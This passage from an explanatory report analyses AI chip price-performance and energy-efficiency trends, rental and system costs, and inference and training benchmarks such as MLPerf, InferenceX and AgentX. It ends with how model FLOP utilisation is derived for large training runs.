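| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia datacenter GPUs | +51% | +15% | +31% |

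The samples used by Epoch AI and by Baily and colleagues include gaming cards, whose prices barely rose. Del Sozzo and colleagues found faster improvement in datacenter GPUs, partly because they counted tensor cores, but Nvidia also charged more for each generation of these GPUs. A company that assumes its budget will buy 51% more speed every year would therefore be far too optimistic.

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 40.8% a year, or 49.7% with sparsity. In *To Store or To Regenerate?*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate when regenerating an image becomes cheaper than storing it. They found that the price of 16-bit speed fell 30% a year, which means speed per dollar grew 43% a year.

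Both rates include the one-time switch to tensor cores. Zheng and colleagues' data go back to the P100, which had none. In their data, the price of a trillion FLOP/s fell from $92 on the V100 of 2017 to $16 on the B200 of 2024, both of which have tensor cores. The price therefore fell only 22% a year, which means 28% more speed per dollar each year. When they used the lowest-precision format each chip supports, the price fell 41% a year, or 69% more speed per dollar, but that rate depends on formats continuing to shrink.

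Mixing formats also affects simple comparisons of two chips. Epoch AI says the H100 provides seventeen times the P100's computation per dollar, about twice the gain at dense 16-bit speed. A seventeenfold gain is roughly what you get by using 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, a speed it reaches only with 8-bit numbers or with sparsity.

Memory bandwidth has become cheaper much more slowly than arithmetic. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, bandwidth per dollar grew 7.8% a year, doubling every nine years. Generating text for a single user depends on bandwidth, so the falling price of FLOP/s overstates how much cheaper that task has become.

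### Weighting chips by what buyers spent

*Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch AI's earlier estimate of price-performance growth. Epoch AI now reports growth of 49% a year since 2023, but it used a different method, so the difference is not evidence that progress has sped up.

The new method covers 24 chips. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total performance of all chips sold by the total spent on them, in 2025 dollars:

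performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold)

The measure of performance is TPP, the bit-weighted speed used in export rules. The 90% interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66%.

Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Because there are only twelve quarters of data, the timing of that jump strongly affects the estimated growth rate. The fitted line gives 49% a year, while the roughly 2.5-fold increase from the first quarter to the last works out to 40%.

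Some of the rise also comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In the last quarter of 2025, more than half the spending went to the GB300, which had 2.33 times the H100's TPP per dollar. If its speeds at different precisions are in the same ratio as those of the closely related B300, its 8-bit speed per dollar is only about 1.5 times the H100's.

Average performance per dollar can change simply because the mix of chips sold changes. In the third quarter of 2024, about a tenth of the spending went to the H20, the slowed-down chip for China, which offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without it, that quarter's average would have been 8% higher. By the end of 2025, H20 sales had disappeared from the data, which raised the average without any technical progress.

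### Missing and private prices

Nvidia usually publishes no official retail price for its best datacenter chips, and large customers negotiate bulk deals. Del Sozzo and colleagues took release prices from online databases and other websites, but found them for only 68 of their 102 chips, so they left the other third out of the per-dollar analysis. The chips without prices may not be typical. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI noticed that GPUs with known prices tended to be faster than those without.

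Discounts can be large. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) cites reports that Microsoft paid a third less than other buyers and that Oak Ridge National Laboratory got nearly half off the GPUs for its Summit supercomputer. Discounts affect the growth rate of performance per dollar only if they change over time. If buyers paid full price for the oldest chips and got a third off the newest, the true annual growth rate would be about three percentage points higher than the rate calculated from 18 years of list prices. With less than three years of prices, the difference would be more than twenty points.

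Even careful estimates of the same price disagree. Epoch AI lists the H100 at $34,000 in its hardware database, but its study of spending uses $30,000 for 2023, falling to $26,000 for 2025. In that study, the GB300 has about seven times the H20's TPP per dollar, while Del Sozzo and colleagues get 5.16 times for the B300. Google did not sell its chips until recently, so Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This makes the TPU v6e look almost six times as good per dollar as the H100, though an outside customer would probably have to pay more for the TPU.

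Inflation has a smaller effect. Del Sozzo and colleagues use nominal dollars, which makes progress look slower than it was. In Epoch AI's series, adjusting for inflation raises growth from 45% to 49% a year. A similar correction would raise Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rate from 40.8% to about 44%.

### Rent

Many AI developers rent chips by the hour, and rents change much faster than list prices. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September 2026 on Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, up 22% in a month. An H200 rented for $4.56 and a B200 for $6.75. A four-year-old chip like the H100 would normally get cheaper, but companies that could not get enough of the newest chips were renting older ones.

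At those rents, the B200 gave only about 11% more 16-bit speed per dollar than the H100. At purchase prices of $40,000 for the B200 and $26,000 for the H100, it gives 48% more. So in a shortage, most of the gain in performance per dollar may go to the owners of new chips instead of the people who rent them. The H200 cost 39% more to rent than the H100 although its arithmetic is no faster, presumably because renters were paying for its larger and faster memory.

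Rental prices are also hard to measure. In mid-October 2026, the H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reported late-November prices of $9.52 an hour for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. The B200 price is 41% above Ornn's September figure, but the two may not be comparable because the EconoTimes price is "implied".

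### The cost of complete systems

A chip needs a server, a network and a building. Pilz and colleagues estimate the hardware cost of an AI supercomputer by multiplying the price of its chips by 1.64 for the rest of the servers, by 1.23 for the network between them and by 0.85 for a typical discount. They cite a 2025 estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt for the data center itself. For one H100 at the 2025 price of $26,000, and without the discount because that price already reflects what buyers paid, the costs are:

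| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Chip | $26,000 |
| Rest of the server | $16,600 |
| Network between servers | $9,800 |
| Share of the building, at 1.56 kilowatts | $18,300 |
| Total | $70,700 |

The chip is therefore only about 37% of the total. These figures are rough. Pilz and colleagues expect their hardware estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost in 90% of cases. An H100 rented out constantly at $3.28 an hour would earn back the $70,700 in about two and a half years, before running costs. Electricity is a small part of the running costs, at about 13 cents an hour if power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rate Zheng and colleagues use.

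Performance per dollar seems to have improved at a similar rate for complete systems and for chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) compared the launch prices of successive Nvidia systems and found that performance per dollar grew about 27% a year, with a similar trend for GPUs alone. Between the A100 and H100 generations, the system price rose from $226,000 to $349,000 in 2023 dollars, a slightly larger percentage increase than that in the number of transistors. Transistors had not become cheaper, so the gain in performance per dollar came from getting more work out of each one.

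Pilz and colleagues' method can't show whether servers and networks are becoming a larger share of the cost, because it applies the same multipliers to every system. The cost of the building depends on power, so it falls relative to performance only as fast as chips become more energy-efficient.

### Performance per watt

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed per watt of rated power grew 55.4% a year for the best Nvidia chip of each year, doubling every 1.57 years. Speed per dollar grew more slowly because the prices of these chips rose 22.7% a year, while their rated power rose only 8.6%.

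Epoch AI's estimate is lower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years for leading GPUs and TPUs. (Its overview of AI chips repeats the 40% but gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which would be growth of only 29%.)

A watt is one joule per second, so dividing a chip's rated power by its speed gives joules per operation, the inverse of performance per watt. Zheng and colleagues found that 16-bit work took 14.14 joules per trillion operations on the P100, 1.28 on the A100 of 2020 and 0.44 on the B200. Their fitted trend shows energy per operation falling 31% a year, which is equivalent to performance per watt rising 45% a year. At each chip's lowest precision, energy per operation falls 42% a year.

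The arrival of tensor cores inflates these trends too. Between the A100 and the B200, which both have tensor cores, speed per watt grew about 31% a year. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, the B300 has the same 16-bit speed as the B200 but is rated at 1,100 watts rather than about 1,000, so its 16-bit speed per watt is about 9% lower. The B300's improvement was in 4-bit work.

Performance per watt has grown more slowly for whole AI supercomputers than in the fitted trends for chips. Pilz and colleagues studied 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025. They divided each system's peak 16-bit speed by the power its data center needed, including servers, network and cooling. This ratio grew 1.34-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 1.43.

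Most of the gain came from new chips, since there was little left to gain from cooling and power conversion. Pilz and colleagues estimate that an AI data center drew 1.22 times the power of its computing equipment in 2019 and 1.10 times in 2025, an improvement of under 2% a year. The series begins when the most common chip was the V100, which already had tensor cores, so it leaves out most of the jump that raises the longer chip trends. Of these rates, 1.34 is probably the best for forecasting.

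### Rated power and actual consumption

Nearly all of these figures use rated power, because few owners publish how much their chips really draw. Pilz and colleagues had reported power for only 15% of their systems. For the rest they used a formula:

power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × data center overhead

The 2.03 multiplier covers processors, network switches and storage, and comes from the specifications of one Nvidia H100 server. The figures owners reported correlated closely with the formula's results (0.97). But because the multiplier is fixed, it doesn't reflect changes in the other equipment's efficiency.

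The formula estimates peak demand, which is the right quantity for sizing a site's power connection, but it overstates the energy used over a year. Peak power was on average 1.5 times the average draw during a benchmark for supercomputers with data on both, and ordinary use can draw less power than a benchmark.

Peak speed also assumes the boost clock, at which a chip soon exceeds its rated power, so dividing peak speed by rated power gives an efficiency that the chip can't sustain. Rated power depends on the product format too. A standard plug-in card can receive only about 300 watts, and 60 of the 102 GPUs in Del Sozzo and colleagues' sample are rated between 200 and 300 watts. Moving a chip from a card to a custom server module allows a designer to raise its rating without changing the underlying technology.

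### What $1 billion or 100 megawatts would buy

A company with $1 billion can buy 25,000 B200s at $40,000 each, the price that Zheng and colleagues use. Those chips have a combined peak of 56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in dense 16-bit work. Pilz and colleagues' formula gives 2.23 kilowatts per B200, so a 100-megawatt data center can run about 44,800 of them, with a combined peak of 101 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

For the same budget and the same power supply five years later, the published rates give:

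| Fixed resource | Now (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | Low rate | High rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion of chips | 56 | 186 (27% a year) | 413 (49% a year) |
| 100 megawatts | 101 | 435 (34% a year) | 913 (55.4% a year) |

The budget buys between 3.3 and 7.3 times as much speed as before, and the power supply supports between 4.3 and 9.1 times as much. The table leaves out the rates that count sparsity or switch to each chip's lowest precision, which would be higher. Even so, the high rate per dollar includes gains from 4-bit arithmetic, and the high rate per watt includes gains from the first tensor cores, and these gains may not recur. The low rates are closer to what Nvidia achieved between chips that already had tensor cores.

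If the $1 billion also had to pay for servers, networks and buildings, it would buy about 9,400 B200s today instead of 25,000. The growth factors would stay the same only if those other costs fell as fast as chip prices, both measured per unit of speed.

The rates also determine whether money or electricity runs out first. The 25,000 B200s need about 56 megawatts. Five years later, $1 billion of chips would need 95 megawatts if performance per dollar grew at its high rate and performance per watt at its low one, but only 20 megawatts in the opposite case. Both extremes are unlikely, because a faster chip improves both ratios. Epoch AI finds that the watts consumed per dollar of AI chips have stayed roughly flat, and if that continues, $1 billion of chips will still need about 56 megawatts.

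## Speed measured in standard benchmarks

Unlike a specification sheet, a benchmark times real software on a defined task, so its result also depends on memory, the links between chips, the clock speed under load and the quality of the program. A benchmark is therefore a better guide to the performance a buyer will get, but a worse measure of the chip alone. A score may improve because of a better chip, a larger system or better software.

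### MLPerf

The best-known benchmarks for AI hardware are the MLPerf suites of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies test their own systems and submit the results, which MLCommons publishes in rounds, about two a year for each main suite.

MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a given quality. In the GPT-3 task, the target was a fixed score for predicting unseen text. Timing continues until the model reaches the target, so submitters gain nothing from using arithmetic so imprecise that it slows learning. Training times also vary by chance, so submitters run each task several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs, and average the rest.

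MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system produces output with a trained model. In the "offline" scenario, the system receives all requests at once and can handle them in any order. In the "server" scenario, requests arrive at random times, and the score is the highest request rate at which the system meets the latency limits for 99% of requests. For the language model Llama 2 70B, the first token must appear within 2 seconds, and the rest must follow at an average of at most 0.2 seconds each. An "interactive" version from 2025 lowers these limits to 0.45 and 0.04 seconds. The output must also be nearly as accurate as a reference version's, which limits how far a submitter can reduce numerical precision.

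In the closed division, everyone runs the same model but writes their own software for it. The open division also allows changes to the model. Submitters check each other's entries before publication, but a company can leave out any task where it expects a poor result.

Round v4.1 of MLPerf Inference, in 2024, had 964 results from 22 organisations (insideHPC, 2024, *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark*). These organisations included chip makers and companies that build servers around the same few chips, such as Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Round v6.1 came out on 16 September 2026. It added tests of AI agents and of systems that look up documents before answering (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS*). It was also the first round to include Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, and AMD entered a system with 512 of its MI355X chips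 (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*).

MLPerf scores describe whole systems. To compare chips, people divide inference throughput by the number of accelerators, or multiply training time by that number to get chip-hours. Neither is an official MLPerf metric. Chip-hours also depend on system size, because larger systems lose more time exchanging data.

### Why training times fell

Nvidia and its partners have submitted results for two large language models over several rounds, which makes it possible to separate the causes of improvement:

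| Task and round | System | Minutes | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, June 2023 | 3,584 H100s | 10.9 | 650 |
| GPT-3, November 2023 | 10,752 H100s | 3.9 | 700 |
| GPT-3, June 2024 | 11,616 H100s | 3.4 | 660 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, June 2025 | 2,496 Blackwell GPUs | 27.3 | 1,140 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, November 2025 | 2,560 Blackwell GPUs | 18.8 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, November 2025 | 5,120 Blackwell GPUs | 10.0 | 850 |

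The record time for GPT-3 fell 3.2-fold in a year, but the number of chips also rose 3.2-fold, so the chip-hours hardly changed. Better software improved Nvidia's time on a fixed system of 512 H100s by 27% over the same period, but at the record size, the losses from coordinating three times as many chips apparently offset that gain. New chips then brought a larger gain. Nvidia's first Blackwell results, in November 2024, showed about twice the H100's speed per GPU, close to the 2.3-fold difference in peak 16-bit speed.

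For Llama 3.1 405B, the best time fell 2.7-fold in five months on chips of the same generation. A system of nearly the same size was about 1.45 times as fast after Nvidia improved the software and moved some of the arithmetic to 4-bit numbers. Doubling the number of GPUs gave the remaining factor of 1.9.

Using record times to measure chip progress would therefore give a rate several times too high. These tasks are also much shorter than real training runs. Even at peak speed, 650 H100-hours would provide less than 1% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

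### Total output against speed per user

In inference, the same system can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly. A bigger batch raises total output, but each token takes longer to produce, and new requests have to wait. A single score is therefore one point on a curve of possible speeds.

MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, which MLCommons published on 9 November 2026, tests systems at many points along this curve. Its tasks come from AI agents that write code or follow office procedures. During such a session, the text the model must take into account grows from a median of about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th, according to NVIDIA (2026). The benchmark checks the agents' calls to outside tools against reference values and separately tests whether they can still solve software problems, so that a submitter cannot gain speed by making the model worse.

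The table shows three points for Vera Rubin. The middle one is from a 32-GPU system running Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The other two, from Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), appear to belong to the same curve.

| Requests at once | Tokens per second, total | Tokens per second per request | Wait for first token (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
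| 5 | 804 | 161 | up to 0.2 s |
| 1,024 | 41,414 | 40 | up to 4.7 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | up to 9.2 s |

From the first row to the last, total output rises 61-fold while each request slows to a fifth of its original speed. In the last step, 50% more requests raise output by only 18% and double the wait for the first token. Nexithon Technologies therefore prefers goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every latency target. Past a certain load, throughput still rises but goodput falls, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish on time.

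Comparisons between chips depend on the chosen point as well. NVIDIA compared Vera Rubin with the GB300, the Blackwell generation's top rack system, at a minimum average of 50 tokens per second per user:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Average tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
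| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

(The average speed per user is higher here than in the previous table because MLPerf averages the speeds of individual requests instead of dividing total output by the number of requests.)

Vera Rubin's advantage over the GB300 is elevenfold per kilowatt and 28-fold per GPU. The Rubin GPU's announced 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth are only about three times the GB300's, so most of the difference must come from other factors. The GB300 system was handling just one request per GPU, which is inefficient, and it exceeded the required speed by 12%. If the required speed had been lower, the system could have used larger batches, and the gap would probably have been smaller. When Nvidia published the comparison, MLCommons had verified the GB300 results, but the Vera Rubin results were still provisional.

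In August 2026, Nvidia had advertised an even larger advantage from its own tests. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) put Vera Rubin's throughput per megawatt at up to 30 times the GB300's. "Up to" usually refers to the point where the two curves are farthest apart. The relevant ratio for forecasting how many tokens a data center can produce is the one at the speed users will actually get, which can be several times smaller.

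### InferenceX and AgentX

MLPerf rounds are months apart, but serving software changes weekly. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis runs a more frequent benchmark, InferenceX, which repeats a test whenever someone changes the software, driver or model. It covers Nvidia GPUs from the A100 to Vera Rubin, three AMD chips, Google's TPU v7 and OpenAI's Jalapeño. The code and data are public, and every point on the charts links to the log of the run that produced it, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*.

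The original tests use requests of fixed length, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis added AgentX, a test that uses traffic from coding agents. SemiAnalysis spent more than $3 million on the dataset. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) argue in *AgentX* that the fixed-length method is inaccurate for today's workloads because agents work in long sessions, reuse most of their earlier text and start helper agents in bursts.

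According to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark*, the first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and only 444 output tokens. AgentX replays the lengths, pauses and branching of these sessions with artificial text. It keeps a chosen number of sessions running for at least 15 minutes and makes the model produce exactly the recorded number of tokens. Each replayed conversation starts with a unique marker. Without it, a system could reuse results stored from an earlier copy of the same session and look faster than it is.

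Such long inputs make the wait for the first token important. InferenceX therefore reports speed per user in two ways. One divides the output by the time after the first token appears, and the other divides it by the whole time since the request. If an agent waits four seconds and then receives 444 tokens at 100 per second, the first measure is 100 tokens per second and the second is 53.

Rankings can change along the curve even when the chips come from the same company. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* listed these results for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro on fixed-length requests, in output tokens per second per GPU:

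| Chip | At 75 tokens/s per user | At 100 tokens/s per user |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 255 | 117 |
| Nvidia B300 | 247 | 193 |
| AMD MI355X | 91 | 57 |

Nvidia's B200 and B300 GPUs are nearly equal at 75 tokens per second, but the B300 is 65% faster at 100. These figures use the best software available for each chip, and differences in that software may account for part of the gap.

Memory size can matter as much as either kind of speed. The GPUs in a GB300 rack have 50% more memory than those in the older GB200. In one fixed-length test, SemiAnalysis found that the extra memory allowed a way of dividing up the work that did not fit on the GB200, and throughput rose by as much as 2.83-fold.

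The differences are even larger between chips with different designs. In *The xPU-athalon*, Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight platforms at Harvard and Meta and found that the best one depended on batch size, text length and model size. A Groq chip has about a tenth of the H100's peak speed but keeps all its data in fast on-chip memory, and it was up to 300 times as fast as the H100 on small operations. Most of that advantage disappears with large models, because each chip holds so little data that the work has to be spread over hundreds of them. Running a 70-billion-weight model takes between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the platform, so speed per chip is of little use for comparing platforms.

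Golden and colleagues also found that Nvidia GPUs drew only 45–60% of their rated power while generating text, whereas AMD's MI300 and the Cerebras and SambaNova chips drew 75–100%. Dividing speed by rated power would therefore understate the energy efficiency of Nvidia's GPUs relative to the other chips on this task.

### Software gains on unchanged chips

Recent gains in inference have been much larger than the 27% that Nvidia gained in a year of training GPT-3. In November 2026, doubleAI used its Maxwell software to speed up DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Its *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that peak throughput on AgentX was three times that of vLLM, a widely used free serving program. With more than a hundred sessions at once, each user got twice the speed. The result even beat all comparable published figures for the GB300. Nvidia's tensor-core speed has grown by 43% a year,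 and at that rate a threefold gain from new chips would take about three years.

Nvidia has also reported a fourfold increase in performance per watt on the GB200 from software alone (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Blackwell GB300 Continues To Set World Records for MoE Pre-Training*). Both companies benefit from reporting large gains, since doubleAI sells optimisation and Nvidia wants buyers to expect their chips to improve with age. The size of a gain also depends on the starting point. A new model often runs on hastily written software at first, and improving that software counts as a gain even if the better performance was already possible.

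Some of the gains come from avoiding repeated processing. Most of the text in an agent's next request is the same as before, and a system can avoid processing it again by keeping the earlier results in a key-value cache. But the cache can outgrow the GPUs' memory. According to Nexithon Technologies, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius tested eight B300s with 512 coding sessions for eight hours. When the system used only the GPUs' own memory, 60% of its prompt processing was of text it had already processed. Moving older cache data to shared flash storage raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold, and the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. The GPUs were the same, but the improved results required additional storage hardware, of a kind WEKA's products are meant to manage.

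Benchmarks also encourage software progress. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 improvements to public serving programs that AgentX had led to by its launch. They expect most of these to help real users too, which would make the benchmark useful. But the benchmark is harder to use as a measure, because scores can rise quickly after a benchmark launches and gives programmers a target.

Forecasts of usable compute need to account for these gains separately. Reusing a cache produces more tokens per operation but doesn't increase operations per second. Someone who triples a data center's FLOP/s to reflect a software gain, and also assumes that models need fewer operations per task, may count the same improvement twice.

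### Google and Amazon against Nvidia

In September 2026, SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* reported the first outside inference results for TPU v7. It found that TPU v7 delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in 8-bit arithmetic. TPU v7 and the B300 have about the same peak 8-bit speed, so the advantage probably comes more from the TPU's lower cost than from faster arithmetic.

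The test used one model, Qwen3.5 397B, which Google had chosen as the first to optimise on its new software. That software was still in private testing, and Google's engineers helped to tune it. To test the same method on different hardware, SemiAnalysis restricted all the chips to 8-bit numbers and one predicted token at a time, and left out configurations that process prompts and write replies on separate groups of chips. This is a fair comparison, but a customer with B300s could use 4-bit numbers, with which the B300 is about three times as fast, so the 50% advantage may not hold in practice.

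Amazon's chips first appeared in AgentX on 25 November 2026. Faisal reports that Trainium3 reached up to 2.28 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 and B300 systems and of AMD's MI355X. In one setup, Trainium3 led the GB300 by only 4%, and the GB300 produced its first token sooner, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). Amazon submitted the preview results itself, and the comparison did not include Vera Rubin.

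Chip makers are involved in nearly all of these tests. Nvidia maintains AIPerf, the program that generates AgentX's traffic, and engineers from Nvidia and AMD contributed to the benchmark. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters* quotes a Google vice-president who welcomes benchmarks that "highlight the cost efficiency and interactivity of Google TPUs". Another agent benchmark, AgentPerf from the testing company Artificial Analysis, counts how many agents a system can serve within set limits, which range from 20 to 180 tokens per second per agent. Forkast points out that Nvidia helped to develop AgentPerf and then came first in it.

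This involvement is partly unavoidable, since the chip's maker usually knows best how to program it. A test without vendor help might only measure how well outsiders had learned to use the chip. InferenceX reduces the danger by mostly using software settings that the public can download and publishing them with the results. Others can then rerun a test if they have access to the same hardware. The choice of tasks is harder to check, because a company can wait to submit until it has a model that runs well, and outsiders don't see the ones that ran badly.

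### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

Benchmarks cover only the combinations of chip, model and software that someone has run. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which allows wider comparisons. The index uses a chip's arithmetic speed, memory and links to other chips to estimate how much of a fixed workload the chip could serve, and expresses the result as a multiple of the GB300's.

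A simpler model that Epoch AI published in May 2026 shows how such an estimate works. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) considers a rack of 72 linked GB200 GPUs running Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights that fills 500 gigabytes in a 4-bit format. A number of users, B, each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Processing the prompts takes about B milliseconds of arithmetic. The chips read the weights only once for the whole batch, which takes 0.9 milliseconds, so arithmetic is the bottleneck.
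2. Writing the replies takes 1,000 steps, and the chips must read all the weights at every step. That takes 868 milliseconds, plus about 0.5B milliseconds to read the users' caches. The arithmetic takes only about 0.5B milliseconds, so memory bandwidth is the bottleneck.
3. The chips can process one batch's prompts while they wait for memory during another batch's replies. The total time is therefore the longer of the arithmetic time, 1.5B milliseconds, and the memory time, 869 + 0.5B milliseconds.
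4. Throughput is the 1,000 × B tokens of output divided by that time.

With 100 users instead of one, the batch takes only 6% longer and the rack produces about 95 times as many tokens. Output stops growing at about 870 users, where arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Beyond that, adding users only slows everyone's replies. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the limit is 130 users.

Real systems are slower than this, so Epoch AI compared the model's predictions with 111 InferenceX runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 on Nvidia GPUs. It adjusted three unknowns to fit the measurements. In the best fit, chips reached 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. The 30% is low partly because the model has no separate term for the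 links between chips, so the time they take shows up as wasted memory bandwidth. This omission is serious when comparing products that differ mainly in their links, and the new index includes them.

The index can differ greatly from peak speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that a GB300 counts as about 25 H100s for agents' work but only 2.5 by 8-bit FLOP/s. A GB300 in a 72-GPU rack counts for about 1.9 times as much as a B300 in an eight-GPU server. The two chips use the same silicon, but in the rack all 72 GPUs can exchange data over fast links.

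Much of the gap between 25 and 2.5 comes from memory size. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory. Kimi K2.6 would take up 500, leaving 140 for the users' caches. At AgentX's median input of 142,000 tokens, one cache needs about 5 gigabytes, so the server has room for about 28 users, or 3.5 per GPU. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes and room for about 4,000 users, or 56 per GPU. That is 16 times as many users per GPU before counting any difference in speed. This rough calculation applies only to large models and long texts. With a small model and short questions, the H100s would have plenty of room, and the ratio would be much closer to the ratio of the chips' bandwidths or arithmetic speeds.

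A measured result is consistent with this. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that the GB300 was about 20 times as fast on AgentPerf as Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. This is only a rough check, because AgentPerf uses different tasks and Nvidia has had more reason to tune software for its newest product than for Hopper.

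The index is a better unit than FLOP/s for estimating how many agents the world's chips can serve. Training depends much more on arithmetic speed, so using the index for training would overstate the newer chips' contribution several times over.

### Why benchmarks make poor long series

The trends in peak speed cover 18 years, but no benchmark of AI chips covers nearly as long a period, mainly because the tasks go out of date. MLCommons replaced GPT-3 with Llama 3.1 405B in MLPerf Training after only two years. InferenceX was less than a year old when it added AgentX. A test that never changed would make progress easier to follow, but it would soon measure work that nobody does any more.

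These benchmarks also leave out old chips. According to SemiAnalysis, the second version of InferenceX covered Nvidia GPUs from the previous four years and AMD GPUs from the previous three. The oldest chip on the current list is the A100 from 2020, and AgentX started with nothing older than Nvidia's H200. So these results can't show what the first tensor cores contributed in 2017. Testing old chips on new tasks would not fully solve the problem, because many current models are too large for the old chips' memory or use number formats those chips don't support.

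A statistician could link successive tasks through a chip that ran both, but each link would add error. If chip B is twice as fast as chip A on an old task, and chip C is three times as fast as B on a new one, the chain makes C six times as fast as A. But the threefold gain may hold only for long texts at one particular speed per user, and A may never have been able to do that work. The measured ratio between two chips also depends on the month of the test, because software for a new chip is immature at first and then improves, while the maker gradually stops working on the old chip's software. These errors may all go in the same direction if companies submit mainly the tasks that suit their newest product.

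## Compute delivered in large training runs

MLPerf training tasks take minutes, but training a large language model takes thousands of chips weeks or months, during which chips fail and engineers stop the job to fix problems. Reports of these large runs are therefore the best evidence for the utilisation term in the formula for usable compute. Few detailed reports exist because the leading labs have become secretive about how they train their models.

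### Deriving model FLOP utilisation

Training alternates between forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, the model uses each of its N weights for one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations. In the backward pass, the program works out how to adjust the weights. For every matrix multiplication of the forward pass, it now needs two of the same size, one for the weights and one for the layer's inputs, which makes another 4N. A dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, therefore needs about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. Dividing by what the chips could have done at peak speed gives the model FLOP utilisation:

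MFU = 6ND / (number of chips × peak speed × time)

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, the operations that relate each token to earlier ones. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), attention adds about 12 × layers × layer width × text length operations per token, so it matters mainly for long texts.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, the experts, and a token passes through only a few of them, so N must count only the weights that one token uses. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 501 billion weights that uses 23.4 billion per token. Its main training stage covered 23.8 trillion tokens and took 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the weights would make the figure about 21 times too high.

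Even the people running a job can miscount the computation it performs. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on 288 H100s at Nvidia with a reported MFU of 54%, one of the highest in the company's fleet. The correct MFU was 18%. The software had calculated MFU as if the experts worked on data 2,048 numbers wide, but the model first compressed the data to 512.

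### Recomputed operations and lost time

Chips often perform more than 6ND operations during training. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, and engineers can save memory by discarding these and recalculating them. Recalculating everything raises the total from 6N to 8N operations per token. MFU excludes this extra work, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes it and is therefore a third higher when everything is recalculated. When Google trained its PaLM model in 2022, MFU was 46% and hardware FLOP utilisation was 58%. Only MFU correctly converts a number of chips into the size of a model's training run.

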